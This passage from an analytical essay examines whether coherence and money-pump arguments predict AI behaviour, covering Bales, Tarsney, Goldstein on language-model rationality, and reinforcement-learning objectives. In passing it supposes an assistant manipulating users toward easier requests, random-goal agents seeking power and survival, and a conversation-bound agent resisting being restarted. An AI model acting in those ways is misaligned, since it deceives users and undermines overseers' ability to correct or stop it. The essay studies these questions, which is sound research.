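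This is a good answer to the worry about swindlers, but the system has another problem. There is nearly always some way to make an infinitely bad outcome slightly less likely, so the system might use all its resources on that and never do anything else. An agent that puts shutdown instructions above everything could have the same problem if it kept looking for ways to reduce the chance of missing one.

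A defender of the argument can assume continuity as a simplification, an option Bales takes seriously, or do without it. Models without continuity have existed since the 1950s. In some of them, the agent compares options on one scale of utility and uses a second scale only to break ties. An AI of that kind would still look a lot like an expected-utility maximiser, so the lack of a money pump for continuity weakens the proof more than it weakens the prediction about how AIs will behave.

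### What immunity is worth

The case for Avoidance is that developers will put enormous effort into making AI systems capable, drop the less capable ones, and use AI to improve the next generation. If exploitability is a handicap, this process should remove it. Bales agrees that the pressure exists but doubts that it will remove exploitability entirely.

His first piece of evidence is that many company boards decide by majority vote, even though companies compete hard. Suppose three directors rank three proposals as follows.

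| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

A board of three directors decides by majority vote. Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each director's own preferences are consistent, but the board's form the same cycle as the delivery robot's. Either nobody exploits boards in this way, or majority voting has benefits that outweigh the losses. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because one benefit of voting is that it gives each director a say, and a single AI system has no obvious use for that.

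Intelligence may make coherence harder. Harris mentions evidence that animals choose more consistently than people do. A mind that draws finer distinctions has more preferences to keep consistent. Ten options contain 120 sets of three that could form a preference cycle, and a hundred options contain 161,700.

Bales also thinks that immunity to exploitation is worth less than it seems, because an agent gains nothing from it if there are no exploiters. To pump the delivery robot, someone would have to know how it ranks the routes, want to take advantage of it, and control the permits. Ordinary events could also lead the robot round its cycle, but that is a reason to fix only the cycles that such events are likely to trigger.

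Real exploiters also use methods that don't depend on the victim violating an axiom. Fraudsters lie, investors profit from knowing more than the people they trade with, and employers and governments use economic power or threats. A perfectly coherent robot will still overpay for a permit if the seller lies about where the route goes, so anyone who wants to cheat it can switch to deception.

However, an adversary with access to an AI's code could run copies of it to search for a series of offers that exploits it, which no human swindler can do to a human victim. Bales mentions access to source code but leaves open how much difference this would make.

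He weighs several drawbacks against these modest benefits. Training effort that goes into removing cycles could instead teach the system to recognise lies or understand the stock market. Full immunity would also require fixing inconsistencies that never come up in training, and these would take up most of that effort.

Another problem arises when an AI helps to train its own successor. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. To make its successor coherent, it has to drop one of these preferences, and it might replace the last with a preference for A over C. The successor will then spend resources to get A instead of C, which is worse by the original AI's preferences. This is a problem for Omohundro's self-repairing machine, which has to judge each repair by the preferences it has before making it. The problem arises only if the AI cares which outcomes occur, regardless of who brings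 them about.

### Too many combinations to check

Exact expected-utility maximisation can also require more computation than any system could manage. An agent choosing which of 50 projects to fund, with no budget limit, can decide on each one separately if their values are independent. But if each project's value depends on which others go ahead, there are about a million billion combinations to consider, and for some kinds of dependence no known shortcut always works.

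Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Camara that makes this precise. For some simple classes of utility function, an agent can work out rational choices in a time that grows manageably with the size of the problem. For a large class of others it can't, so it must either settle for approximately maximising its utility, or satisfy the axioms but give up on even approximately achieving what it originally wanted. The agent with 50 projects could choose with perfect consistency by treating their values as independent, but it might choose very badly.

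I think this is the best objection to Avoidance, because it separates coherence from capability. Developers who select for good results may well prefer a system that pursues a complicated goal approximately, with some inconsistencies, to one that pursues a simple goal consistently.

Intractability is still a problem if the claim is only that AI will act as if it maximised expected utility, because a system that always made the right choices would have solved the computation somehow. Bales nevertheless thinks that intractability doesn't refute Avoidance. A system can describe the world more coarsely, which makes the calculation manageable but loses detail. Or it can approximate the calculation, and expected utility theory will still be a fairly good model of what it does.

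### Paying to go round in a circle

Bales's objection to Informativeness is that any behaviour maximises some utility function. In his example, an agent pays a penny to swap its apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. It seems to have lost three pence because its preferences are cyclic.

But suppose the agent values having particular foods at particular times. A banana after the first offer, a carrot after the second and an apple after the third are each worth 5 pence to it, and anything else it holds at those times is worth nothing.

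| Plan | After offer 1 | After offer 2 | After offer 3 | Value | Fees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse every trade | apple | apple | apple | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Stop after one trade | banana | banana | banana | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Stop after two trades | banana | carrot | carrot | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Make all three trades | banana | carrot | apple | 15 | 3 | 12 |

This agent cares about the whole sequence of things it holds, so paying to go round the circle is now its best plan. This is no longer a money pump, because a final outcome includes everything the agent cares about. Having a banana, then a carrot, then an apple, and being three pence poorer, is a different outcome from having an apple throughout, not just a slightly worse version of it.

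The same trick makes any behaviour count as maximising expected utility, by assigning a utility of 1 to whatever the agent actually does and 0 to everything else. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that this works even for an "agent" that does nothing. Harris notes that this is useless for prediction because we learn the utility function only by watching what the agent does.

The theory is informative only if we limit how finely outcomes may be divided. Gustafsson's rule, which treats two outcomes as the same whenever rationality requires indifference between them, permits some fine distinctions. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, he considers someone who would rather stay at home than go to Rome, would rather go to Rome than go mountaineering, and would rather go mountaineering than stay at home. These preferences need not form a cycle, because staying at home when the alternative is mountaineering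 may be cowardly, and a person can reasonably care about that. Staying at home as a coward and staying at home without being one are then different outcomes. But Gustafsson thinks it irrational to care, for its own sake, that one could once have had the same thing for free, because that opportunity is a sunk cost. Under his rule, therefore, someone can't escape a money pump by treating "A less the fee, when I could have kept A" as a different outcome from simply having A less the fee.

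The rule also permits the fruit agent's preferences, since it isn't irrational to want a banana at breakfast and a carrot at noon. But suppose the agent is trading vouchers for one piece of fruit to be delivered on Friday, and cares only about Friday's fruit and its money. If it pays to go round the circle, it ends up with the apple voucher it started with and three pence less. Defending it would mean saying that it values an apple more after holding two other vouchers, and Gustafsson's rule allows this only if there is some reason to care about those vouchers. Indexing preferences to times therefore doesn't protect an agent when everything it trades matters only on the same later date.

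Gustafsson's rule is hard to use for predicting AI because it concerns what a rational agent may care about, while a trained system may respond to features that no sensible person would care about, such as the order in which offers appear in its context. An observer can get round this by listing the relevant outcomes before seeing any choices. The hypothesis that the system maximises expected utility over that list then has some content, because it could turn out to be false.

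Bales proposes restricting the utility functions we attribute to AI, using what we know about training or an assumption that the functions are fairly simple. We also need to restrict the probabilities we attribute to the system, since strange enough beliefs can explain any behaviour too. His example is a utility function that adds 1 for every game of chess won, anywhere and at any time. A system that maximised it would probably try to survive and acquire resources, but much of that prediction comes from the assumption about its goal. Bales suggests that it might be more useful to study which goals AI systems are likely to develop, and to use expected utility theory alongside other models, including game theory.

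### Coherent within a task but not across tasks

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues combine these objections and conclude that rationality doesn't require complete preferences, a question on which Thornley took no position. They argue that the choice rules Thornley and Petersen proposed give reason to doubt Decision-Tree Separability itself. They also observe that many deployed systems, such as those trained with deep reinforcement learning, are too approximate for expected utility theory to describe fully.

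Those who make this case suggest other ways to predict what AI will do. One is to study particular training methods and algorithms, although the conclusions may not hold if developers change their methods. Another is to ask which systems will be economically competitive or will spread most successfully. A third is to ask what a system could compute with the resources it has, an approach they consider neglected.

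Their proposal for designing AI is a system that is coherent within each task but not across tasks. They first consider an assistant whose reward R(s, c) depends on the state of the world s and the context c, such as the user's instructions. Over a whole series of situations its utility is

U = R(s₁, c₁) + R(s₂, c₂) + … + R(s_T, c_T).

Suppose an assistant earns a reward of 3 for an easy request and 1 for a difficult one. It can increase its total by persuading users to ask for easier things. To remove this incentive, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would give the assistant complete preferences among histories with the same schedule of contexts, and preferential gaps between histories with different schedules. This generalises Thornley's proposal about lives of the same length. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build such an assistant at scale.

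The example also shows that coherence can sometimes be informative. We can predict that the first assistant will try to manipulate its users because we know how it is rewarded and that it adds up those rewards across contexts. We could not predict this from its coherence alone.

### Coherence where exploitation is likely

The most natural reply to Bales is to make a weaker claim, and he proposes a version of this himself. Training and competition may push AI systems towards expected-utility maximisation without getting them all the way there. The push should be strongest in situations that the systems often meet and where exploitation is a serious risk. Since AI systems will deal with people, they might become immune to the money pumps that people could carry out. This limited immunity would bring most of the benefits with far fewer drawbacks, and covering fewer situations would also make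 the computation easier.

This weaker claim is plausible, but it is little help in predicting what the system would do in situations unlike any it has met, such as an opportunity to seize a great deal of power.

### Whether an incoherent agent has a reason to reform

Katja Grace, who thinks that agents face some pressure towards coherence, has asked whether incoherent agents have any more reason to become coherent than to become less so. Suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It can sell an apple for $1 and buy it back for $2, which leaves it a dollar poorer even though it never accepted anything it considered worse. But it can also buy an apple for $1 and sell it for $2, which leaves it a dollar richer.

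The agent can reach any amount of money by repeating these trades, without making one it objects to. It is therefore implicitly indifferent between all those amounts, and losing a dollar gives it no clear reason to change. It could conclude by similar reasoning that becoming more coherent would be an improvement, or that becoming less coherent would be. Grace has the impression that people become more coherent over time, and she asks for an explanation that would also apply to alien AI minds.

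One answer is that the agent prefers more money to less when it compares the two directly, and it could give direct comparisons priority over long chains of trades. Money-pump arguments rely on the same kind of comparison when they count it as a loss to pay for something one could have kept. But an agent with incoherent preferences need not give direct comparisons priority, so this answer relies on a principle the agent may not accept.

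Grace's question matters less for an agent whose preferences come from training, because training can change them whether or not the agent sees a reason to change them. It matters again if a system edits itself or designs its successor, because its existing preferences then determine what counts as an improvement.

### Power-seeking with the goals left open

Bales argued that we need to know something about an AI's goals before we can use expected utility theory to predict much. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, examines how much we can predict while knowing almost nothing about those goals. He is sceptical of the argument from exploitation, so he simply assumes that the agent maximises expected utility.

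He generates the agent's utility function at random, assuming that no outcome is more likely than another to receive a given utility, that no range of utility functions is ruled out, and that the agent almost certainly prefers some outcomes to others. He then measures the agent's power at a point in a decision tree by the set of prospects it can bring about from there. One position can give more power than another in several ways, which support predictions of different strength.

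| The more powerful position | What the random agent does |
|---|---|
| Offers every prospect that the other offers, and more | Is more likely to choose it |
| Extends beyond the other's prospects in every direction | Chooses it with probability 1 |
| Offers every prospect that the other offers, and more, once some outcomes are swapped | Is at least as likely to choose it |
| Extends beyond the other's prospects in every direction, once some outcomes are swapped | Is more likely to choose it |

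Survival is usually an example of the first kind. An agent that stays alive can do nothing, which leads to much the same prospect as being destroyed, but it also has other options.

The first result is not trivial, because it does not hold for every agent. Suppose the organiser offers to seal the lottery ticket for free. An unsealed ticket offers every prospect that a sealed one does, plus the option to sell. The sophisticated ticket holder still prefers the seal, because it doesn't trust itself with the extra option. An expected-utility maximiser in Tarsney's framework would never prefer fewer options. So once we fix the outcomes in advance, expected utility theory does make a prediction about power, and an agent that violates independence can behave differently.

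Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what his random agents will do. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them and leave the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any one to 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each. An agent that assigns utility 1 to three of the outcomes and 0 to the fourth gets an expected utility of 1 in the first position and 5/6 in the second. An agent that assigns utility 1 to only one outcome and 0 to the rest gets 1/3 in the first position and 1/2 in the second. Which position a random agent is more likely to choose depends on which kind of goal is more common, and the three conditions don't determine that.

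The results are more useful when an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost any expected-utility maximiser would find this attractive, unless it already expected to do very well or stood to lose a lot by trying. Tarsney thinks his results may be of relatively little use for predicting what AI will do in a world where many agents limit each other's power.

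Tarsney leaves open what happens if agents also care about their own actions. An agent might dislike seeking power so much that it would refuse to do so even when power would help it reach its other goals. He suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's goals, we should consider such an aversion no more likely than an attraction to power. But developers do know something about the goals they are training for, and they can try to make an aversion more likely. Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will resemble random ones.

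## The case that language models cannot be coherent

Tarsney assumes that his agents maximise expected utility, and Bales allows that training could push real systems partway towards this. The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that the way language models produce text prevents them from ever becoming expected utility maximisers.

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. A separate step then turns those probabilities into output. Greedy selection always takes the most likely token. Sampling, which is roughly what ChatGPT uses, draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Goldstein claims that either method will give incoherent answers across separate questions, however large the model is. In his view, picking the most likely description of an action is a different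 task from picking the action with the highest expected value.

### From inconsistent answers to a sure loss

Suppose claims A and B cannot both be true, and someone asks a model in separate prompts whether A, B, and "A or B" are true. The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.8 for "A or B". Those probabilities are coherent, but if the model always gives the more probable answer (greedy selection), it answers no, no and yes, which cannot all be correct.

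Some philosophers think that people may reasonably assert their best guesses, even if these sometimes conflict. Goldstein doesn't try to refute them, but turns to stated probabilities, where the same pattern leads to bad bets. Suppose someone asks the model how likely each claim is, and the model divides its probability among three hypotheses, each coherent by itself.

| | Weight | A | B | A or B |
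|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Hypothesis 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Likeliest answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

Hypothesis 1 gives the most likely answer for A and for B because the other two hypotheses differ from each other on both. For "A or B", those two give the same answer, and their combined weight is greater than Hypothesis 1's. A person unsure which hypothesis is true would use the weighted averages of the three hypotheses' answers, and those averages are consistent with each other.

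Goldstein then asks the model for the price at which it would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet that pays $100. The model's prices are $30 for A, $40 for B and $30 for "A or B". A bookmaker sells it the first two bets for $70 and buys the third from it for $30. If A or B turns out true, the model collects $100 on one bet and pays out $100 on another. If neither does, no bet pays out, so the model loses $40 either way. Sampling makes the model easier to exploit, because its price for the same bet may be $10 in one prompt and $30 in the next. The bookmaker can then buy the bet for $10 and sell it back for $30.

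### Cycles from orderly rankings

Goldstein's argument about preferences has the same structure. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.4 to the ranking A, B, C, and 0.2 each to B, C, A, to C, A, B and to C, B, A. In pairwise choices, it then gives a probability of 0.6 to choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. Greedy selection turns these probabilities into the delivery robot's cycle, although none of the four rankings contains a cycle. Bales's board of three directors got its cycle the same way, from votes instead of probabilities. If someone asks the model in separate prompts whether it would pay a little for A rather than B, B rather than C, and C rather than A, it answers yes each time.

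Goldstein overstates the case in saying that a cycle is guaranteed once the model spreads its probability over enough rankings. Suppose a model chooses between any two options in proportion to fixed weights of 3 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C. It picks A over B with probability 0.6, B over C with probability 0.67, and A over C with probability 0.75. A spread over all six possible rankings, with no more than a third on any of them, produces these figures, yet the most likely choices are transitive. Whether greedy selection leads to a cycle therefore depends on how the probability is spread, which the architecture doesn't determine.

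When a model samples its choices, a cycle can occur but need not. In Goldstein's example, the model accepts all three trades in a row only about 22% of the time (0.6³). But an exploiter can repeat any offer the model refuses, and if the fees are too small to affect the odds, the model will complete the cycle after five offers on average. This can happen even with two options, since a model that picks A over B 60% of the time will eventually pay to swap A for B and then pay to swap back.

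These random reversals look more like a preferential gap than a cycle under Thornley's behavioural definition of preference. But a model that receives each offer in a fresh prompt has no record of the options it turned down, so it can't follow Thornley's rule for avoiding losses.

The model also doesn't know which offers are coming, and a money pump in the strict sense requires that it does. An experimenter could describe the whole series in every prompt, but that would be a different question, and the model's answers to the shorter prompts don't show how it would answer the longer ones.

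### Meaning and uncertainty

Goldstein assumes that an ideally rational model's token probabilities would reflect the meanings of sentences, a condition he calls semantic coherence. For example, "yes" to "is A true?" should be as likely as "no" to "is A not true?" Real models do not fully meet this condition. A model that has learned that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space may be unable to answer "Who was the first woman to travel to space?" GPT-4 made this kind of error much less often than GPT-3.

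A model without semantic coherence could still make its outputs consistent. If it answers "no" for A and for B, it could raise the probability of "no" for "A or B" from 0.2 to 0.51, making "no" the more likely answer, but it would then predict text less accurately. A model's training loss is usually minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If "yes" follows the question about "A or B" 80% of the time, this change raises the average loss from 0.72 to 1.02 bits.

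Another problem is which answers to settle first. Suppose exactly one of three equally likely claims is true. A model that answers no to two of them must answer yes to the third to stay coherent, although the third is no likelier than the others. To do this across separate prompts, the model would need a fixed order of priority among questions, whatever order people ask them in. Goldstein leaves open whether any procedure could do this for a whole language.

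Goldstein also assumes that the model is uncertain about claims of likelihood and preference. Without this uncertainty, the model could average the three hypotheses internally and put all its probability on "21%". He argues that the texts a model learns from disagree about likelihoods as they do about everything else, so an accurate predictor of text will spread its probability across different answers. He adds that developers penalise extreme predictions during training.

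This argument is persuasive for a model that only imitates text by many authors. However, a model that always picks its most likely answer can be coherent without being certain. If it puts more than half its probability on one coherent hypothesis, its most likely answer to every question will be the one that hypothesis gives, so its answers will be consistent. The same is true of rankings. A model that samples its answers needs more certainty, because any remaining uncertainty will sometimes produce a conflicting answer.

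### The agent of the model and the agent of the context

All of Goldstein's examples use separate prompts. In a single conversation, the model's earlier answers are part of the input for the next one. Once the conversation contains the answers 30% for A and 40% for B, 70% may be the only answer a capable model can give for "A or B". Goldstein accepts that nothing in the architecture rules out coherence within a single conversation.

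He therefore distinguishes two candidates for the agent. The agent of the model would have one set of beliefs and desires across all the model's conversations. The agent of the context has beliefs and desires that emerge in one conversation and end with it. His result is a problem for the agent of the model but may not be one for the agent of the context.

Goldstein compares the context agent to a resolute chooser. If it has taken A over B and B over C, it will stay with A when someone offers it C. But if the conversation had begun with a choice between B and C, followed by one between C and A, the same model could have ended up ranking B above A. Goldstein leaves open whether the agent's first choices create coherent preferences or override incoherent ones.

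Several philosophers locate the agent in the individual conversation rather than the whole model. David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, describes what users talk to as a "quasi-agent" tied to a thread of conversational memory. Goldstein himself, in a comment on the blog pauldfr, says it is misguided to look for a single set of beliefs and desires for a whole model.

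Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, add that at each token a language model draws on internal information it computed at earlier tokens, as well as on the written words. They cite an experiment in which Claude had to write a line rhyming with "grab it". A feature representing "rabbit" became active before Claude had written any of the line. If the provider switched models halfway through the line, the new model would read the same words but compute its own internal states, and might end the line with "habit" instead. A planning agent could lose an unwritten plan in this way, though it would keep a written one.

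Separate conversations may also have more in common than Goldstein's examples suggest. Beckmann and Butlin discuss an account on which training after the text-prediction stage concentrates a model on one character, the helpful assistant. A stable character would tend to make the same choice in different prompts, leaving less of the uncertainty that Goldstein's argument depends on. But the character isn't always stable, and some prompts can change it mid-conversation.

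Whether the owner of the money is protected depends on what the conversations share. Suppose a shop runs one model in thousands of separate chats that all spend from the same account. Even if each chat is coherent, a customer can open a new chat for every trade and lead the shop through a series of trades that leaves it with the same goods and less money. The shop could prevent this by giving every chat a record of past trades.

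Goldstein hopes people could make AI safer by using money pumps to take resources from hostile systems. This would be harder against an AI that keeps records, as one capable enough to be dangerous probably would. Goldstein also suggests keeping conversations short, so that stable preferences have less time to form. But he warns that a context agent might resist having its conversation restarted, since its successor might not share its goals.

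### Coherent states inside the model

A model's outputs could be incoherent even if something inside it is coherent. In the example about A and B, the token probabilities are coherent. Some researchers treat such probabilities as the model's degrees of belief, and others train classifiers on its internal activity to detect whether it represents a sentence as true.

Goldstein answers that these states don't do what beliefs do. A belief leads to action by combining with a desire, which makes some actions more attractive than others, whereas token probabilities lead directly to outputs. Token probabilities can't be expected values either, because the probability of "A or B" is the sum of the two probabilities, while its expected value is a weighted average of the values of A and B. If A is worth 10 and B is worth 20, "A or B" is worth between 10 and 20.

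Goldstein concedes that a model could have learned to weigh beliefs and desires somewhere in its layers. He illustrates this with a person trapped inside a language model who controls only its token probabilities. The person could have sensible goals and even hide a call for help in the bets, but Goldstein says the bets would still be incoherent, so an observer could not work out the person's beliefs from them. However, someone who controlled the probabilities and wanted to bet well could put all of the probability on the right price. The example works only if something forces the person to spread it over several prices, so it still depends on the assumption about uncertainty.

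Few theories of belief demand perfect coherence, since people fall short of it too. Goldstein thinks the failures of language models differ in kind from those of people, because people roughly maximise expected value, with noise and particular biases, while language models simply follow their token probabilities. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) makes this contrast harder to maintain. It reports that GPT-4's probability judgments break the addition rules in ways that resemble human errors, and that language models' answers to repeated questions vary in a pattern similar to people's. Even a perfectly coherent language model would follow its token probabilities, so following them doesn't show that a model lacks beliefs and goals.

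In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein note that coding agents break a goal into parts, run tests and revise plans that fail, behaviour that is naturally described in terms of beliefs and desires. But they also point out that the user supplies the goal, that current agents start each session without lasting memory, and that small changes in a prompt can change behaviour considerably. They consider the question unsettled.

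### What reinforcement learning changes

Goldstein sets aside reinforcement learning from human feedback as irrelevant because the system still selects its output from probabilities over tokens. It does, but his argument also requires those probabilities to measure how likely text is. *We Shouldn't Expect AI to Ever be Fully Rational*, a forum post that shares his doubts, observes that a model trained to imitate text receives the same reward whether it wins or loses at chess. Reinforcement learning that rewards wins instead shifts probability towards winning moves, even if they were rare in the original text.

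Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The best policy under that penalty gives answer a a probability proportional to

p₀(a) × exp(r(a)/β)

where p₀ is the original probability, r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. In Goldstein's cycle, the original model favours C over A by 0.6 to 0.4. If A earns the most reward and C the least, the likeliest choice switches to A once r(A) − r(C) exceeds about 0.41β. The cycle then disappears. Sampling leaves some randomness, but an exploiter gains less from it as the probabilities become more extreme. If the model picks A 99% of the time, it takes about a hundred offers on average to make it swap A for B and back again.

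These effects are reliable only where training rewards the better answer. A model trained to win games and write working code may still give answers about bets that resemble those in its training text.

Reasoning before answering weakens the premise in another way. The model can write down the three hypotheses, calculate the average and then answer "21%". It is still predicting tokens, but the calculation makes that answer nearly certain. The uncertainty is now in the reasoning, since a separate prompt may lead the model to consider different hypotheses. Its answers will be coherent across prompts only if its reasoning reliably reaches compatible conclusions.

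Training can therefore change how often a model contradicts itself by a lot, even when the architecture is fixed. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) supports this. It presents working Dutch books and money pumps against language models, but also finds that interventions affect the models' violations of rationality.

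## What training objectives require of later choices

The five views disagree partly about whether training alone makes an agent's later choices agree with its earlier plans. For reinforcement learning, much of the answer follows from the mathematics of the objective. An agent that exactly optimises the usual objective is dynamically consistent, but several objectives that designers use to handle risk or safety do not guarantee this.

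### Discounted reward and the Bellman equation

The standard model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, in which the odds of each new state depend only on the current state and the agent's action. The agent tries to maximise the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward at step 0, r₁ is the reward at step 1, and so on. The discount factor γ is usually a little below 1, so later rewards count for less. For tasks that end, such as games, designers often set it to 1.

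Let V(s) be the highest expected total available from state s. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over actions a of [R(s, a) + γ × expected V(s′)]

where R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and s′ is the next state. The equation lets an algorithm learn from single steps, because it links the value of each state to the values one step later.

To see why an exact optimiser is consistent over time, take two plans that differ only in what the agent does after reaching state s at step t. Suppose the agent reaches s with probability p. At the start, the values of the two plans differ by

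p × γᵗ × (W₁ − W₂)

where W₁ and W₂ are the expected totals of the two continuations, measured from s. Rewards from before s, and from branches that never reach it, cancel out. Since p and γᵗ are both positive, the plan that is better at the start is still better at s.

This argument holds only if the objective weights each branch by its probability and the relative weight of two future rewards stays the same as they approach. An objective can violate either condition. The guarantee also covers only reward, so an agent that pursues its reward with perfect consistency can still look inconsistent to someone tracking its money.

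### Ten at step 5 or fifteen at step 7

Suppose two agents can each choose between a reward of 10 at step 5 and a reward of 15 at step 7. One agent multiplies each reward by 1/(1 + delay), which is called hyperbolic discounting. The other multiplies each reward by 0.9 once for every step of delay.

| When the agent compares | Hyperbolic: 10 at step 5 | Hyperbolic: 15 at step 7 | 0.9 per step: 10 at step 5 | 0.9 per step: 15 at step 7 |
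|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 1.67 | 1.88 | 5.90 | 7.17 |
| Step 2 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 7.29 | 8.86 |
| Step 5 | 10.00 | 5.00 | 10.00 | 12.15 |

The hyperbolic agent at first prefers to wait, is indifferent at step 2, and then prefers the earlier reward. The other agent always values the later reward at 1.215 times the earlier one.

The hyperbolic agent has a valid utility function at any single step, so it can satisfy all four axioms at every step. It can still be dynamically inconsistent because its utility function changes over time. If it foresees this change, at step 0 it will accept a deal that locks in the later reward but cuts it from 15 to 14, because 14/8 is more than 10/6. It could have had the full 15 by waiting. The deal works like the seal in the ticket game.

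Consistency doesn't require the same discount everywhere. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, asked which ways of valuing the future a rational agent could have. His agent ranks pairs, each made up of a state and a policy to follow from it, as well as lotteries over such pairs. He assumes that the ranking doesn't depend on the time or on how the agent reached the state, and he adds seven axioms:

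1. Asymmetry: the agent never prefers each of two things to the other.
2. Negative transitivity: if it does not prefer X to Y, or Y to Z, it does not prefer X to Z.
3. Independence.
4. Continuity.
5. Irrelevance of unrealisable actions: two policies are equally good from a state if they produce the same behaviour from there, whatever they would do in situations that can't arise.
6. Dynamic consistency: the agent prefers "take action a, then follow plan 1" to "take action a, then follow plan 2" exactly when it prefers plan 1 to plan 2 after taking a.
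7. Horizon continuity: following one policy for n steps and then another gets ever closer in value to following the first one forever, as n grows.

Negative transitivity rules out preferential gaps. To satisfy it, the collector who can't rank the album against the egg, or against the egg less a dollar, would have to stop preferring the egg to the egg less a dollar.

Pitis proves that the utility of such an agent follows a rule much like the Bellman equation, except that the discount may vary with the state and action. The discount may exceed 1 in places, provided the agent discounts the future in the long run. Every objective with a fixed discount satisfies the seven axioms, but some preferences that satisfy them fit no fixed discount. The axioms exclude the hyperbolic agent because the weight it puts on a step depends on how far that step is from the present.

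The sixth axiom covers how an agent ranks plans before and after an action, but not before and after a chance event, which is where independence applies. The ticket holder ranks its plans the same way just before and just after declining the seal. Its preference reverses only when the ticket survives the first draw.

### Which goals a reward can express

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that we can think of every goal as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what this assumes. They treat a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. If the reward may depend on the whole history, the four axioms are enough to represent a goal this way, because the reward for each step can be the utility that the step adds.

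In practice, designers usually want a reward that depends only on the latest step. This takes a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. It requires that putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the difference in utility between them by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1. With all five axioms, and only then, utility has the form

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h).

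The hyperbolic agent breaks the fifth axiom. It prefers a reward of 10 now to 15 in two steps, but adding five empty steps before both rewards reverses its preference. No constant discount factor between 0 and 1 can produce this reversal.

A reward that depends only on the latest step can't express some simple goals. One such goal is to take different actions in two states, no matter which action goes with which state. Whether the agent's second action is right then depends on its first. The usual remedy is to add the earlier action to the state. A numerical reward also ranks every pair of histories, so it leaves no preferential gaps. This is why Thornley and his co-authors had to make the reward in one game depend on the lengths the agent had chosen in earlier games.

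Bowling and colleagues discuss a further axiom, sequential consistency, which follows from independence. It requires an agent to rank two continuations of a history the same way whether that history is certain or only one of several that might occur. They think even people who reject independence will find sequential consistency much harder to reject.

However, the ticket holder rejects the axiom. The holder prefers to sell if the ticket is certain to survive, but to keep it if survival is only possible. Bowling and colleagues explain the axiom as meaning that good behaviour after some history should not depend on pasts that never happened. Machina denied this, arguing that a risk the agent has borne may still matter. The axiom clearly states one side of the dispute about Decision-Tree Separability, but it adds no new argument against Machina's view.

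The paper's example of the axiom is someone who would rather have $110 in 101 days than $100 in 100 days, but who takes the $100 on day 100. This example fits the fifth axiom better, because it involves no alternative past. The person's choice changes because they now measure the delays from day 100 instead of from the original date.

Safety constraints can also lead an agent to violate sequential consistency. Suppose a robot must keep its expected damage at or below 1 unit. A coin toss decides whether it has to use a rough road, where driving fast delivers 10 parcels and causes 2 units of damage, while driving slowly delivers 6 parcels and causes none. Before the toss, the plan to drive fast has an expected damage of 1, so the limit allows it. Once the robot is on the road, driving fast has an expected damage of 2, so a robot that applies the limit again at that point will slow down. The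 designers need to decide whether the limit applies to the whole episode or to each point in it.

### Risk-averse objectives

A simple way to make an agent cautious is to maximise its average total reward minus a penalty for variance. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives a reward of 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If it always chooses 1, its total averages 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. If it chooses the opposite of what it received, its total is always 1. If the penalty exceeds 2 per unit of variance, the best plan is to choose the opposite, so an agent that has received 1 must turn down another 1. If the agent compared its options afresh at that point, it would take the 1, because both options are then certain. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, warns that a variance penalty can penalise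 a change that improves every outcome.

Researchers now more often use conditional value at risk (CVaR). At level α, it is the average of the worst α share of outcomes. It equals the ordinary average when α is 1 and approaches the worst case as α approaches 0. Writers on finance call CVaR "coherent" because it meets four conditions on measures of risk. These conditions differ from the four axioms of preference, and CVaR violates one of those axioms, independence.

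An example from *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this. An agent has an even chance of arriving in state 1 or state 2. In state 2 it receives 10. In state 1 it can take 0 for sure or accept a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.6 and loses 50 with probability 0.4. At level 0.75, its plans compare as follows.

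| When the agent compares | Gamble in state 1 | Take 0 in state 1 |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | (0.2 × −50 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.05 × 100) ÷ 0.75 = 0 | (0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 10) ÷ 0.75 = 3.33 |
| On arrival in state 1 | (0.4 × −50 + 0.35 × 100) ÷ 0.75 = 20 | 0 |

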